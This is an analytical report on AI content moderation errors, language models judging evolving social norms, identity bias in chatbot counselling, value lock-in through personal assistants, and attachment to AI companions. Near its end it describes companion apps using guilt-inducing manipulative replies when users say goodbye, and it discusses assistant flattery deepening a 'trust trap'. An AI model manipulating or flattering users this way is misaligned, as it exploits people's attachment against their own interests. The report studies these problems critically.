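Google will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool like this and that it wants to work on other problems. It does not mention bias, and it is not offering customers direct help with switching to a replacement. Newer models may well handle mock insults better, but researchers will no longer be able to run the drag queens' tweets through Perspective to see whether its errors have changed.

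### Tests with language that changes

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and moderation tools on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, written between 2017 and 2022, and compared the results by year. On later posts, most of the models were worse at recognising hate and better at recognising harmless posts. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score for detecting hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022, while its score for harmless posts stayed at about 0.74.

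Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that the models rely on older meanings. In Britain, for example, "gammon" used to mean only ham but is now also a political insult. If the researchers are right, missing new insults is a bigger danger with an ageing model than wrongly flagging new customs.

However, the mix of posts in the sample also changed. One small model labeled every post harmless in every year, yet its F1 score for harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Because its answers never changed, the rise implies that the harmless share of posts grew from about 50% to 71%. Such a shift lowers a model's F1 score for hate even if the model is no worse. For example, a model that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 25% of harmless ones would score 0.78 when half the posts are hateful and 0.67 when 30% are. So part of GPT-4o's decline is probably unrelated to changing language.

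A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined one, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning. A system that handles new words correctly should classify both versions the same way. GPT-4o classified them differently in 9% of the pairs, and six of the 20 systems did so in more than 10%. Perspective did so in only 3% and had the highest accuracy score on this test.

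This is the most direct measurement of a reaction to newness itself, because only the word is new. New words make verdicts less stable, but the published rates combine changes towards "hateful" with changes towards "harmless", so they don't show that the systems treat new words as a threat. A new word is also a much smaller change than a new norm.

The usual tests of hate speech detection would not reveal such weaknesses. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the systems on four standard benchmarks and on their own tests of changing language. The systems that did best on the benchmarks did not reliably do best on the new tests. Most of the correlations between the rankings were slightly negative, but the uncertainty around each includes zero, so the benchmarks seem uninformative about how systems handle changing language rather than misleading.

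### Meta's rule on calling people mentally ill

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct. The rules forbid users to insult people as mentally ill on the basis of characteristics such as race or religion, but Meta added an exception for "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious debate and the casual use of words like "weird". Facebook users may therefore call gay people mentally ill. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental illness half a century earlier.

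Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, defended the new rules in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), arguing that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. A second, practical argument for the exception is that a filter that removed every post connecting gender with mental illness would remove much of the discussion about the diagnosis of gender incongruence, including posts by transgender people who object to its old classification as a mental disorder. The WHO moved the diagnosis out of its chapter on mental disorders only in 2018, and clinicians still disagree about it.

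GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, said Meta's changes gave people permission to target LGBTQ people and other groups. The exception that lets users call people mentally ill is hard to defend as a principle of free speech, because it covers only gender and sexual orientation. People argue about religion in Congress too, but a user who calls Catholics mentally ill for their faith still breaks the rule. Meta could have allowed discussion of diagnoses without allowing the insult.

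People at Meta, not a classifier, made this decision, but it changed the correct label for posts that classifiers were already screening. The sentence "Gay people are mentally ill" broke the rules at the start of the week and was allowed by the end. If an automated system removed it both times, Meta's auditors would count the first removal as correct and the second as a mistake. A critic who considers the insult harmful would say that the new policy treats a false negative as the correct result.

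### Meta's error rates and its move to AI

Kaplan also estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta then reduced its automated enforcement and concentrated on illegal and severe material. It now publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct under its own rules. Social Media Today quoted figures for the third quarter of 2025 of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave figures of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

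If 91% of removals are correct, nine in every hundred are wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) presents the errors as a share of everything people post, which makes them look much smaller. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter, but 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Meta also discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

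The improvement since January 2025 may be real, but it could have causes other than better recognition. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes much less will also make fewer mistakes. Looser rules and a focus on clear-cut cases can raise precision even if the software understands minority speech no better. The global average would also hide a much higher error rate for a small group, as in the living funerals example.

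In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced it would shift more enforcement to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. It said these systems could adapt to slang, changing code words and "niche subcultures" in languages spoken by 98% of people online. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had taken over about half of all review requests by June. Meta aimed to raise that share to at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year.

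Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. If people get 10 of every 100 decisions wrong, the models get 8.7 wrong, which would be a worthwhile gain over billions of decisions. But the average error rate can fall while errors on a minority's posts rise. Suppose people misjudge 10% of every group's posts, while the models misjudge 20% of posts by a subculture that writes 2% of the total. The models still average 8.7% if they misjudge about 8.5% of everything else.

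Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. This is sensible for settled rules, but if those reviewers misunderstand a new custom, a model that judges it correctly will score lower.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews that some Meta employees gave to The Guardian. They said that the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Some of the remaining teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff. Meta replied with the 13% figure. Both accounts could be true, because employees hear about the difficult cases and an average consists mostly of easy ones. Employees whose colleagues have lost their jobs also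 have reason to dislike the change, but they are among the few people who can see the errors from inside the company.

### No Kings and other removals

No Kings is an American protest movement against President Trump that has drawn millions of participants since 2025. On 17 October 2026, it held nearly 3,000 events to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. The page was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 p.m.

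Meta apologised and gave two explanations on successive days. On Saturday its spokesman, Andy Stone, said No Kings had triggered automated systems by posting, sharing or commenting very frequently. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

On Sunday, Stone gave a different cause, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). Meta's engineers had found that a Claude tool was reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at roughly four times the normal rate. Stone said this resembled "automated bot traffic rather than an ordinary human browsing our systems". He did not say which tool it was, who was running it or what it was for. About an hour after the suspension, an automated review concluded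 that the account should not have been taken down.

Neither explanation concerns anything that No Kings wrote. If the second is right, Meta's system reacted to the speed of reading, so the incident isn't evidence that it treats protest as a harm. Using an AI tool to read social media may be a newer practice than the protest itself. The mistake still took a movement offline on one of its most important days, and the change of explanation made it harder for the organisers to believe either one.

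Legum, whose newsletter is critical of Meta, lists other actions that the company called errors. In September, Instagram suspended Albanian groups protesting a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Meta also initially rejected advertisements for *Musk*, a documentary critical of Elon Musk. Legum presents these as part of a pattern of actions against Trump's critics. The list would be stronger evidence of that pattern if it also included cases involving people who aren't Trump's critics.

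In Brazil, both sides in a presidential race complained about Meta. In October President Lula's re-election campaign accused the company of restricting his posts in favour of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It also complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. A court ordered Meta to treat both men equally. Meta denied bias and blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case, saying that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Prosecutors argued that Meta's explanation was weaker because the errors differed between the candidates. Wallace also mentions a restriction on the page of a Senate candidate in Florida, which Meta again blamed on its systems.

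LGBTQ businesses have similar complaints. Jimenez Larios (2026), in *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta's moderation machine*, describes bars, kink clubs and queer nonprofits in San Francisco whose Instagram accounts vanished, some with tens of thousands of followers. Some accounts returned within a day, others returned only after a public outcry, and some never returned. The owners were especially worried in late September because they relied on Instagram to reach the more than 200,000 visitors they expected for the Folsom Street Fair.

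Leather bars are not a new norm, and some of their posts may break Meta's rules on sexual content. The complaints don't show how many removals were wrong, or whether ordinary bars lose their accounts less often. Meta restored some accounts, which suggests that it considered at least those removals mistaken. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that other users have also faced mistaken deletions on both Facebook and Instagram, and that appeals often go to another AI system.

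These incidents show that wrongful removals affect new movements as well as long-established minorities, but not that newness caused the removals. Estimating the effect of newness would require using Meta's records to compare new and established groups that behave in the same way.

### Harms that stay online

The same systems also miss a lot of harmful material. In a test on Reddit posts by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service scored between 0.02 and 0.13 for detecting hateful posts, depending on the year, and missed nearly all of them. In the test by Proebsting and colleagues, the service wrongly flagged about a fifth of harmless comments. The texts and perhaps the versions of the service differed, but together the results suggest that a tool can flag too much of one kind of speech and too little of another.

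Harrison Dupré reports that Meta has left up AI-generated videos of child abuse and of coaches touching young athletes inappropriately, even after users reported them. Changing customs do not make such videos hard to judge. Meta does report progress on nudity and sexual activity, which it says fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% on Facebook in the first half of 2026 because language models found posts that its earlier systems had missed. Violent and graphic content became more common over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events.

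New forms of abuse are a harder problem, because people trying to avoid a filter can choose words that also have an innocent meaning. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) compiles a list of 19 words that have both an ordinary and a contemptuous sense. It gives "snowflake" as an example of such a word, which can refer to the weather or to a person the speaker considers weak. It also cites earlier work in which hate speech classifiers lost more than 10 to 15% of their accuracy score on posts from a different period than their training data.

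Blocking specific words doesn't solve the problem. Franzese and colleagues cite another study in which keyword matching produced false positive rates of up to 76% when distinguishing hate speech from merely offensive language. Language models can use context, but they tend to classify a word that is offensive today as having always been offensive. To reduce this bias, the researchers hid each word and showed the model only its dictionary definitions.

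## How do language models judge practices that are newer than their training?

A language model learns from text that ends at a certain date, but people keep asking it questions for months or years afterwards. If they ask about a custom that had barely begun by that date, the answer depends on what people wrote about older, similar customs. Many of those writers may have held views that others have since dropped.

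Researchers can test how a language model judges newer practices by training it only on old text and comparing its judgments with today's norms. Training a model on current text and waiting for norms to change would take decades.

### Twelve questions for a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They used it to calculate how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were. Descriptions of events after 1930 scored as more improbable, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. Anomaly detectors use the same kind of score, but it does not measure a model's moral judgments, which require a separate test.

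Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, ran such a test. They took old survey questions, mostly from Gallup polls of 1936 to 1969, and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is". The twelve sentences covered:

- **Marriage and sex:** interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations and contraception.
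- **Work and office:** paid work for married women, women in high political office and openly gay teachers.
- **Life, death and force:** abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, smacking children and police permits for guns.

The researchers first asked talkie to complete a sentence with a one-word judgment. They then put that word into the sentence and asked for a reason of at most twelve words. Because a model's answers vary, they repeated this 25 times for each sentence and prioritized the side that came up most often. They also gave the same sentences to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of the twelve sentences.

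The 1930 model's answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This is one completion out of many, and the reasons rarely repeated. It expresses disapproval by predicting harm, in this case an unhappy couple, rather than by calling the marriage sinful or improper.

The forecast may have been accurate for some couples. Many American states banned such marriages in 1930, and families and neighbours could make life miserable for those who married anyway. A model trained on the writing of that time could learn that these marriages often went badly without learning that other people's hostility was the reason. The diagnosis of ego-dystonic homosexuality likewise overlooked the role of other people's hostility in causing patients' distress.

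In 94 of its 300 initial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side. The researchers then limited its first answer to two options, so the count of ten disagreements depends partly on a forced choice. In ordinary use, someone who asks GPT-5.5 about a contested practice may well get no verdict.

Ten out of twelve is also not an estimate for moral questions in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects. For the four that came from the American General Social Survey, they started with the questions on which opinion had moved furthest. None of the twelve practices was new in 1930, because each sentence had to make sense to a reader of that time. The experiment therefore shows how verdicts on familiar practices go out of date, which engineers would call real concept drift, but not how a model judges a practice that is missing from its training text.

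### A record of what people published

Yakura and colleagues warn against treating the model as a person from 1930 and describe it as an extension of "what was written and preserved". People who could write and publish produced most of the surviving text, and much less survives from everyday speech and marginalised groups.

The model's verdicts agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll results on five of the eight Gallup questions. Tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls also came up to four decades after the model's training text, so a mismatch could also mean that public opinion had changed in between. The comparison is too weak to establish whether the model represents the public of 1930.

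Some modern material also got into talkie's training. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could give details about the Second World War and the United Nations, and they used Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. This contamination would probably make talkie more modern, so it is unlikely to explain the disagreements with GPT-5.5. The differences in size and style between the two models are a bigger concern. Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web text, and Yakura and colleagues suggest using it for a closer comparison.

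Yakura and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to see how contact with the past affects people. They had 240 people in Britain and the United States each talk to one of the two models and predict its verdicts. Those who talked to the 1930 model lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest, from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

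Participants generally found GPT-5.5 familiar and close to their own values, though some thought it had a liberal bias. That familiarity makes it hard for users to notice whatever dated views the model has. One participant said of the 1930 model, "It made me wonder what we believe now that future generations will find shocking."

### A user's sexuality as an explanation

Current chatbots may give homosexuality too much importance, though they don't usually call it an illness. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026 with 50 questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups that people had sent to a counselling website. The researchers submitted each question unchanged, then with a sentence saying the writer was straight, and then with one saying the writer was gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender.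 They ran every version three times and recorded a behaviour if it appeared in at least one run.

| Behaviour in the replies | No identity added | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mentioned the user's identity** | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| **Dwelt on it needlessly** | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| **Made stereotyped or unfair assumptions** | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

A gay man asked why he could no longer laugh. The reply suggested that many gay men use humour "as a social shield", although he had not mentioned using humour that way. Another man was depressed because of chronic pain, and ChatGPT advised, "Don't isolate, especially as a gay man." A lesbian who wrote about loneliness was told that nothing about her identity was a problem, although she had not suggested that it was.

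The practical advice was otherwise much the same in all three versions, and the researchers did not consider most of the 39 mentions needless. When users said they were straight, however, ChatGPT ignored it in 48 of 50 cases. This difference is hard to defend on the grounds that people mention their sexuality because they think it matters, since that reasoning applies at least as strongly to people who say they are straight.

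In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on six models. They used 1,307 social media posts by people in distress, most of whom had expressed suicidal thoughts or written about self-harm. They added a short sentence to each post, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant", and compared nine marginalised identities with four majority ones. They also tested "student", "teacher" and the posts with no added sentence.

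The identity had very little effect on whether a model refused to help, recognised the risk of suicide or suggested a crisis service, but it did change how the model explained the distress. On one set of posts, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to a marginalised identity in 8.7% of replies and to a majority identity in 0.3%. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 8.9% and 0.2%.

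Immigrants fared worst, with Gemini linking their distress to being an immigrant in 34% of its replies to the same posts. In one pair of replies, a model listed "financial worries" among the troubles of a white writer who was anxious about rent. When the writer was described as an immigrant instead, the model replaced "financial worries" with "your immigration status".

Discrimination does cause distress, and a counsellor who never considered it would miss something important. Goel and colleagues also point out that an explanation may be true even if the post doesn't support it. But this writer had already said what was wrong, and a statistical fact about a group is a poor reason to replace a person's own account. Irving Bieber's analysts made a similar mistake when they looked for the kind of family their theory predicted.

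Newer models were not reliably better. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, almost never blamed the writer's identity, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so often. A prompt written with a clinician's help made a large difference, reducing the share of replies that blamed a marginalised identity to below 1% across the six models. It also made the models mention identity less in general, so some users may have lost relevant support.

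*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp et al., 2026) tested eight models for "overpathologizing", which means framing a normal emotional reaction as a clinical disorder. Most of the models made this error in nearly every attempt to elicit it. However, a program played the client and rewrote its lines for up to five rounds until the model failed. The test shows that someone can lead these models into the error, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

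The identities in these studies are all older than the models, so the evidence about new customs is indirect. If a chatbot tends to attribute a person's troubles to whatever makes that person unusual, it may attribute someone's insomnia to living apart from a spouse. A researcher could test this by adding "I live apart from my husband" to posts about insomnia.

### What counts as a basic need?

A model can also keep using an old idea when a newer one is available. Disability boards in Poland decide whether someone needs constant or long-term care based on whether the person can meet their "basic life needs" alone. For *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including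 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Physicians and psychologists rated the people's level of functioning about equally, but psychologists granted support in an average of 5.4 of their ten cases, compared with 3.7 for physicians. The models averaged 3.6, close to the physicians' average.

Interviews suggested a reason. Most physicians understood basic needs as bodily tasks such as eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included relationships and communication. Only two of the seven models mentioned psychological or social needs, and mainly in terms of expressing basic needs and staying safe. Someone who can cook and dress but can't manage a conversation with a stranger could lose support under this definition. Defining disability mainly by bodily deficits can therefore cause false negatives.

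The World Health Organization adopted a broader standard in 2001 that also covers how people take part in everyday life. The models' training text must have included plenty of discussion of it. A model can therefore be trained on decades of writing about a newer norm and still not apply it.

The models' narrow reading may be justified, because the Polish regulation itself refers to "an impairment of bodily function". The study also has no correct answers to compare the models' answers with, and its samples are small. It shows that the models' answers matched the view of one profession in a dispute between two.

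Wodziński and colleagues also gave the models and the experts a questionnaire on intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one may be wrong. The models averaged 41 points out of 45 and the experts 29. Higher scores were not associated with more consistent decisions in either group, so a chatbot that readily says it could be wrong may still apply the old definition.

### Rules, judgment and silence

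Companies try to shape these judgments by writing down how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new version of what it calls Claude's constitution in January 2026. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes these documents as combining broad objectives, prohibitions, rules and ways to resolve conflicts between them. The documents also set out character traits such as curiosity and honesty.

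How a model judges a new custom depends largely on what it should do when no rule fits. Anthropic's constitution says that clear rules are predictable and easy to check but "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgment "can adapt to novel situations". Tomašev and colleagues think that guidance favouring judgment should in principle cope better with change.

That seems right for a case like living funerals, where a rule against cheerful talk about one's own funeral would be absurd. But a model learns its judgment from its training data. The 1930 model reproduced the prejudice against interracial marriage even though nobody gave it a rule about such marriages.

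Rules have the advantage that people can find and change them. The American Psychiatric Association's board changed its manual with one vote, years before many of its members came to agree. A company can likewise rewrite a rule in a day, but it may need to retrain a model to change how the model tends to judge.

A model can also decline to judge, as GPT-5.5 did in almost a third of its initial answers. This avoids condemning a harmless practice, but it has drawbacks. A neutral chatbot in 1970 might have told a gay man that most psychiatrists considered him ill and a few disagreed, which would have been accurate but not very comforting. Someone also has to decide which questions are open. Most people would now find it offensive if a chatbot presented both sides on whether people of different races should marry.

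### Can personal assistants slow a change in norms?

Value lock-in happens when one period's values are fixed in systems that then slow or prevent their revision. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of how this could happen with personal AI assistants. In the model, it can happen without anyone forbidding anything, because each assistant stores what its user used to value.

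Suppose a woman once told her assistant that couples who live apart must be unhappy. She is now changing her mind because several of her friends live apart and are doing well. The assistant still relies on her earlier view, so it suggests flats for two and sympathises when she mentions her friends. Each suggestion pushes her a little back towards that view.

The model uses three quantities. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that work best in the society around the user. At each step, the assistant updates its record:

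M(t+1) = M(t) + λ × (V(t) − M(t))

The learning rate λ is the share of the gap that the assistant closes in one step. If λ is 0.1, the record moves a tenth of the way towards the user's current values. The user changes too:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + w × (E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random change

Here w is how fast the user learns from experience, and the alignment strength α is how strongly the assistant draws the user towards its record. The name is confusing because "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what people want. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the term may not be standard.

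Now suppose that the norm moves at a steady speed v, and leave out social influence and random change. After a while the user and the record move at the same speed as the norm, each some distance behind it. The record moves by λ × (V − M) per step, so the gap between user and record must be v/λ. The user moves by w × (E − V) − α × (V − M), which must also equal v. Substituting v/λ for V − M gives the user's distance from the norm:

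E − V = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, the distance would be v/w. The assistant multiplies that distance by 1 + α/λ, so the ratio of alignment strength to learning rate determines how much the assistant holds the user back. The table applies the equations with w at its default of 0.05.

| Alignment strength α | Learning rate λ | Steps behind a steadily moving norm | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
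|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (no influence)** | Any | 20 | 14 |
| **0.1** | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| **0.5** | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

A strong pull does little damage if the record is up to date, as the last row shows. In simulations of sudden changes, Tomašev and colleagues found that recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

They also prove that, under steady change, the combined error of user and assistant always grows with α, so no fixed, positive alignment strength is best. Users have trouble noticing the problem because the gap between user and record is v/λ, which does not depend on α. A stronger pull leaves them further behind the world without widening the gap between them and their assistant. In the model, people use the assistant less only when its record stops matching their values, so they keep relying on it. Tomašev and colleagues call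 this a "trust trap", and flattery by the assistant would make it worse.

### A delay or a lock?

In the basic model, "lock-in" after a single sudden change is only a delay. In one simulation with α at 0.5, people appear to stay stuck until the run ends, 120 steps after the change. With the other settings at their defaults, the equations imply that 37% of the original gap would remain at that point and keep shrinking. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system always settles. Once the norm stops moving, the record catches up with the user and its pull disappears.

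An extension of the model produces a more lasting effect. It adds values that the developer has fixed, for example in a written constitution, and these exert a permanent pull on every assistant's record. If this pull is as strong as the learning rate, and α and λ are both 0.1, users settle halfway between the new norm and the developer's values. Companies can revise their documents, so the outcome depends heavily on how often they do.

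In another extension, institutions follow public opinion, so slower change among users also slows changes in laws and policies, which gives users less to adapt to. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as users learn from experience, norms move at half the pace that outside events would otherwise set, even without assistants. They move at a third of that pace when α equals λ, and at a seventh when α is five times λ.

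These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Tomašev and colleagues chose the settings for their simulations, and a step could be a day or a year. They also assume that everyone has an assistant, that all assistants behave alike and that the population never changes. The last assumption leaves out a major way norms change, as older people die and younger ones grow up with different views.

The central result also follows closely from the model's design, because an assistant in the model can pull its user only towards the past, so a stronger pull is bound to slow change. Real assistants may also speed up change by telling people about customs they have never encountered. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is good evidence that chatbots can change minds,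 but it counts against the idea that they mainly preserve old opinions.

The most important assumption is that E, the direction society is moving in, is right. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the model does not distinguish useful change from harmful change. If society were drifting towards accepting cruelty, an assistant that reminded people of their earlier values would help them, but this would still count as an error in the equations.

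The same difficulty affects their proposed remedy, which is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever the user falls behind E. To do this, an assistant would first have to know what E is, which is exactly what people disagree about when a norm is emerging.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

Raising the learning rate seems simpler, and it works well in the model because the assistant can read the user's values without error. Real assistants have to infer those values from what people say and do, and people are inconsistent.

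In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how inconsistent people are when choosing which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of children, past drinking, criminal record and the years of life they would gain. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of these recurred twice in every session, with the order of the features and patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

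The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, they reversed their judgment on the repeated cases 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when four features favoured each patient than when nearly everything favoured one.

Suppose an assistant tries to keep up with the views of 1,000 users on some practice by comparing one old answer from each user with one new answer. Fifty of the users have changed their minds, and everyone gives an answer contrary to their own view 10% of the time, at random. The assistant will find a difference in 41 of the 50 people who changed and in 171 of the 950 who didn't, so only 19% of the apparent changes are real.

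Comparing the majority of five old answers with the majority of five new ones raises that share to 75%. But the assistant can adapt only after collecting five new answers, and until then a person adopting a new custom has an assistant that still relies on the old ones. A higher learning rate lets the assistant adapt to real change sooner but also makes it follow random errors.

Some of the instability in the kidney study followed a pattern: many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, which would look the same in the participants' choices. People may have been tired, in which case an AI system should probably follow their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

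Another group of 153 people kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. Models trained on their answers had higher error rates than models of the steadiest participants, by 16 percentage points in one comparison. Predictions for this group also usually got worse as people made more choices after training.

The study covers days, while norms usually change over years. Its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so doctors might be more consistent. But a longer study would still have the basic problem that a record of choices does not include the reasons for them. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to explain their choices. If a woman says she was tired when she approved of couples living apart, her assistant has a reason to ignore the answer, whereas if she says she has watched three friends do it happily, it has a reason to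 update its record at once.

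## Is attachment to an AI companion a new norm or a harm?

Some people now talk to a chatbot as they would to a friend or partner. They may use an app built for this, such as Replika or Character.AI, or a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about whether this is harmful, and it is too early to know whether most people will come to accept it. OpenAI's safety systems already look for signs of such attachment.

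### How common is it?

The share of people who turn to chatbots for company or support depends on which use a survey asks about. In February 2026, 4% of American adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. For adults under 30, the figures are 7% and 20%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

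The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of online American adults used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 31% considered the chatbot a friend (about 8% of all online adults), and only 11% would rather talk to it than to friends or family (about 3% of all online adults). In Verasight's November 2025 poll, *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, 6% of adults said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. Attachment therefore seems much less common than asking a chatbot for personal advice.

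Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) cites another Pew survey, in which 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation. The 72% figure in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* includes everyone who had tried an AI companion at least once. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), 80% of teenagers who use AI companions still spend more time with real friends than with AI companions.

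It is less clear that social use of chatbots is growing. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time, and the average frequency of use did not change significantly. In June 2026, 39% of American adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, and 19% thought the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*.

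### What OpenAI calls emotional reliance

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI announced that it would add "emotional reliance" to its standard safety tests. The category covers users who seem so attached to the model that they are neglecting other people, their own well-being or their responsibilities. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users around then, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

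OpenAI concedes that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of these conversations. At its estimated rate, a million users would include 1,500 who are heavily attached. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would produce almost 1,000 false positives.

OpenAI trains its models to encourage contact with other people. In its sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks the user, says it wants to add to what people offer rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. The reply is mild, and a lonely person might welcome the question, but the user has only stated a preference and has not mentioned neglecting anyone. About 3% of online Americans share that preference, 20 times the share of users OpenAI estimates to be heavily attached. The two figures come from different populations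 and measure different things, but they suggest that the reply could reach many people who don't meet OpenAI's definition of heavy attachment.

On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about reliance, the October model followed OpenAI's guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time across all the mental health topics. These scores show that the model learned the behaviour OpenAI wanted, but the tests did not measure whether users became less lonely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists the reliance score under "disallowed content", next to hate and extremism, though OpenAI disallows a type of reply by the model, not the user's feelings.

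Other developers set different limits. Anthropic requires users to be 18, while OpenAI allows them from age 13. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and the model can give emotional support while caring whether the person has other support too.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard to 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if the exchange could distort users' beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. They did not count deferring to a chatbot by itself, and write that they "do not aim to pathologize such dynamics". The most common serious problem was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

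This standard respects adults' choices, but it is hard to apply. Users rated the worrying conversations higher than average, so their approval at the time is poor evidence of what they would endorse later.

The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps used manipulative replies, such as ones that made the user feel guilty for leaving. These replies kept people talking for longer.

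### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

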